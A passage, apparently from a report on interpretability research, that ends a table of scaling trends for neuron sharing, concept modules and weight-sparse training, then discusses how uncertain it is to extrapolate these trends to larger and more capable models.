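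| Shared neurons grow with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 | Ten times as many neurons bring 3 to 5 times as many clear ones, whose share falls to between a third and a half of its former level | About 100 million to 30 billion parameters |
| Concept modules have only a small cost | Developers can name some of the concepts behind each output, while the earlier computation stays obscure | Up to 8 billion parameters |
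| Weight-sparse training costs 100 to 1,000 times more compute | Fully readable circuits stay confined to small models and narrow subjects | Up to tens of millions of non-zero parameters |

The forecasts are extrapolations for models much larger than these, and Steerling's late-training problem shows that a difficulty can appear only at full scale. Capability is a separate source of uncertainty, because if concepts do become alien beyond human level, a trend measured in weaker models could reverse with no sign of this in the earlier data.

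The forecasts also differ by task. If researchers only need to explain a known behaviour, and shared components do the same thing wherever they are used, larger models could be easier to interpret. If researchers need to rule out every dangerous mechanism, the work probably grows with the model unless nearly all new behaviours reuse components that are already understood, or automated explanations become cheap to produce and reliable. Sharing between languages would help with either task, since one explanation could cover the same behaviour in many languages, but it would not reduce the number of different things a model can do.
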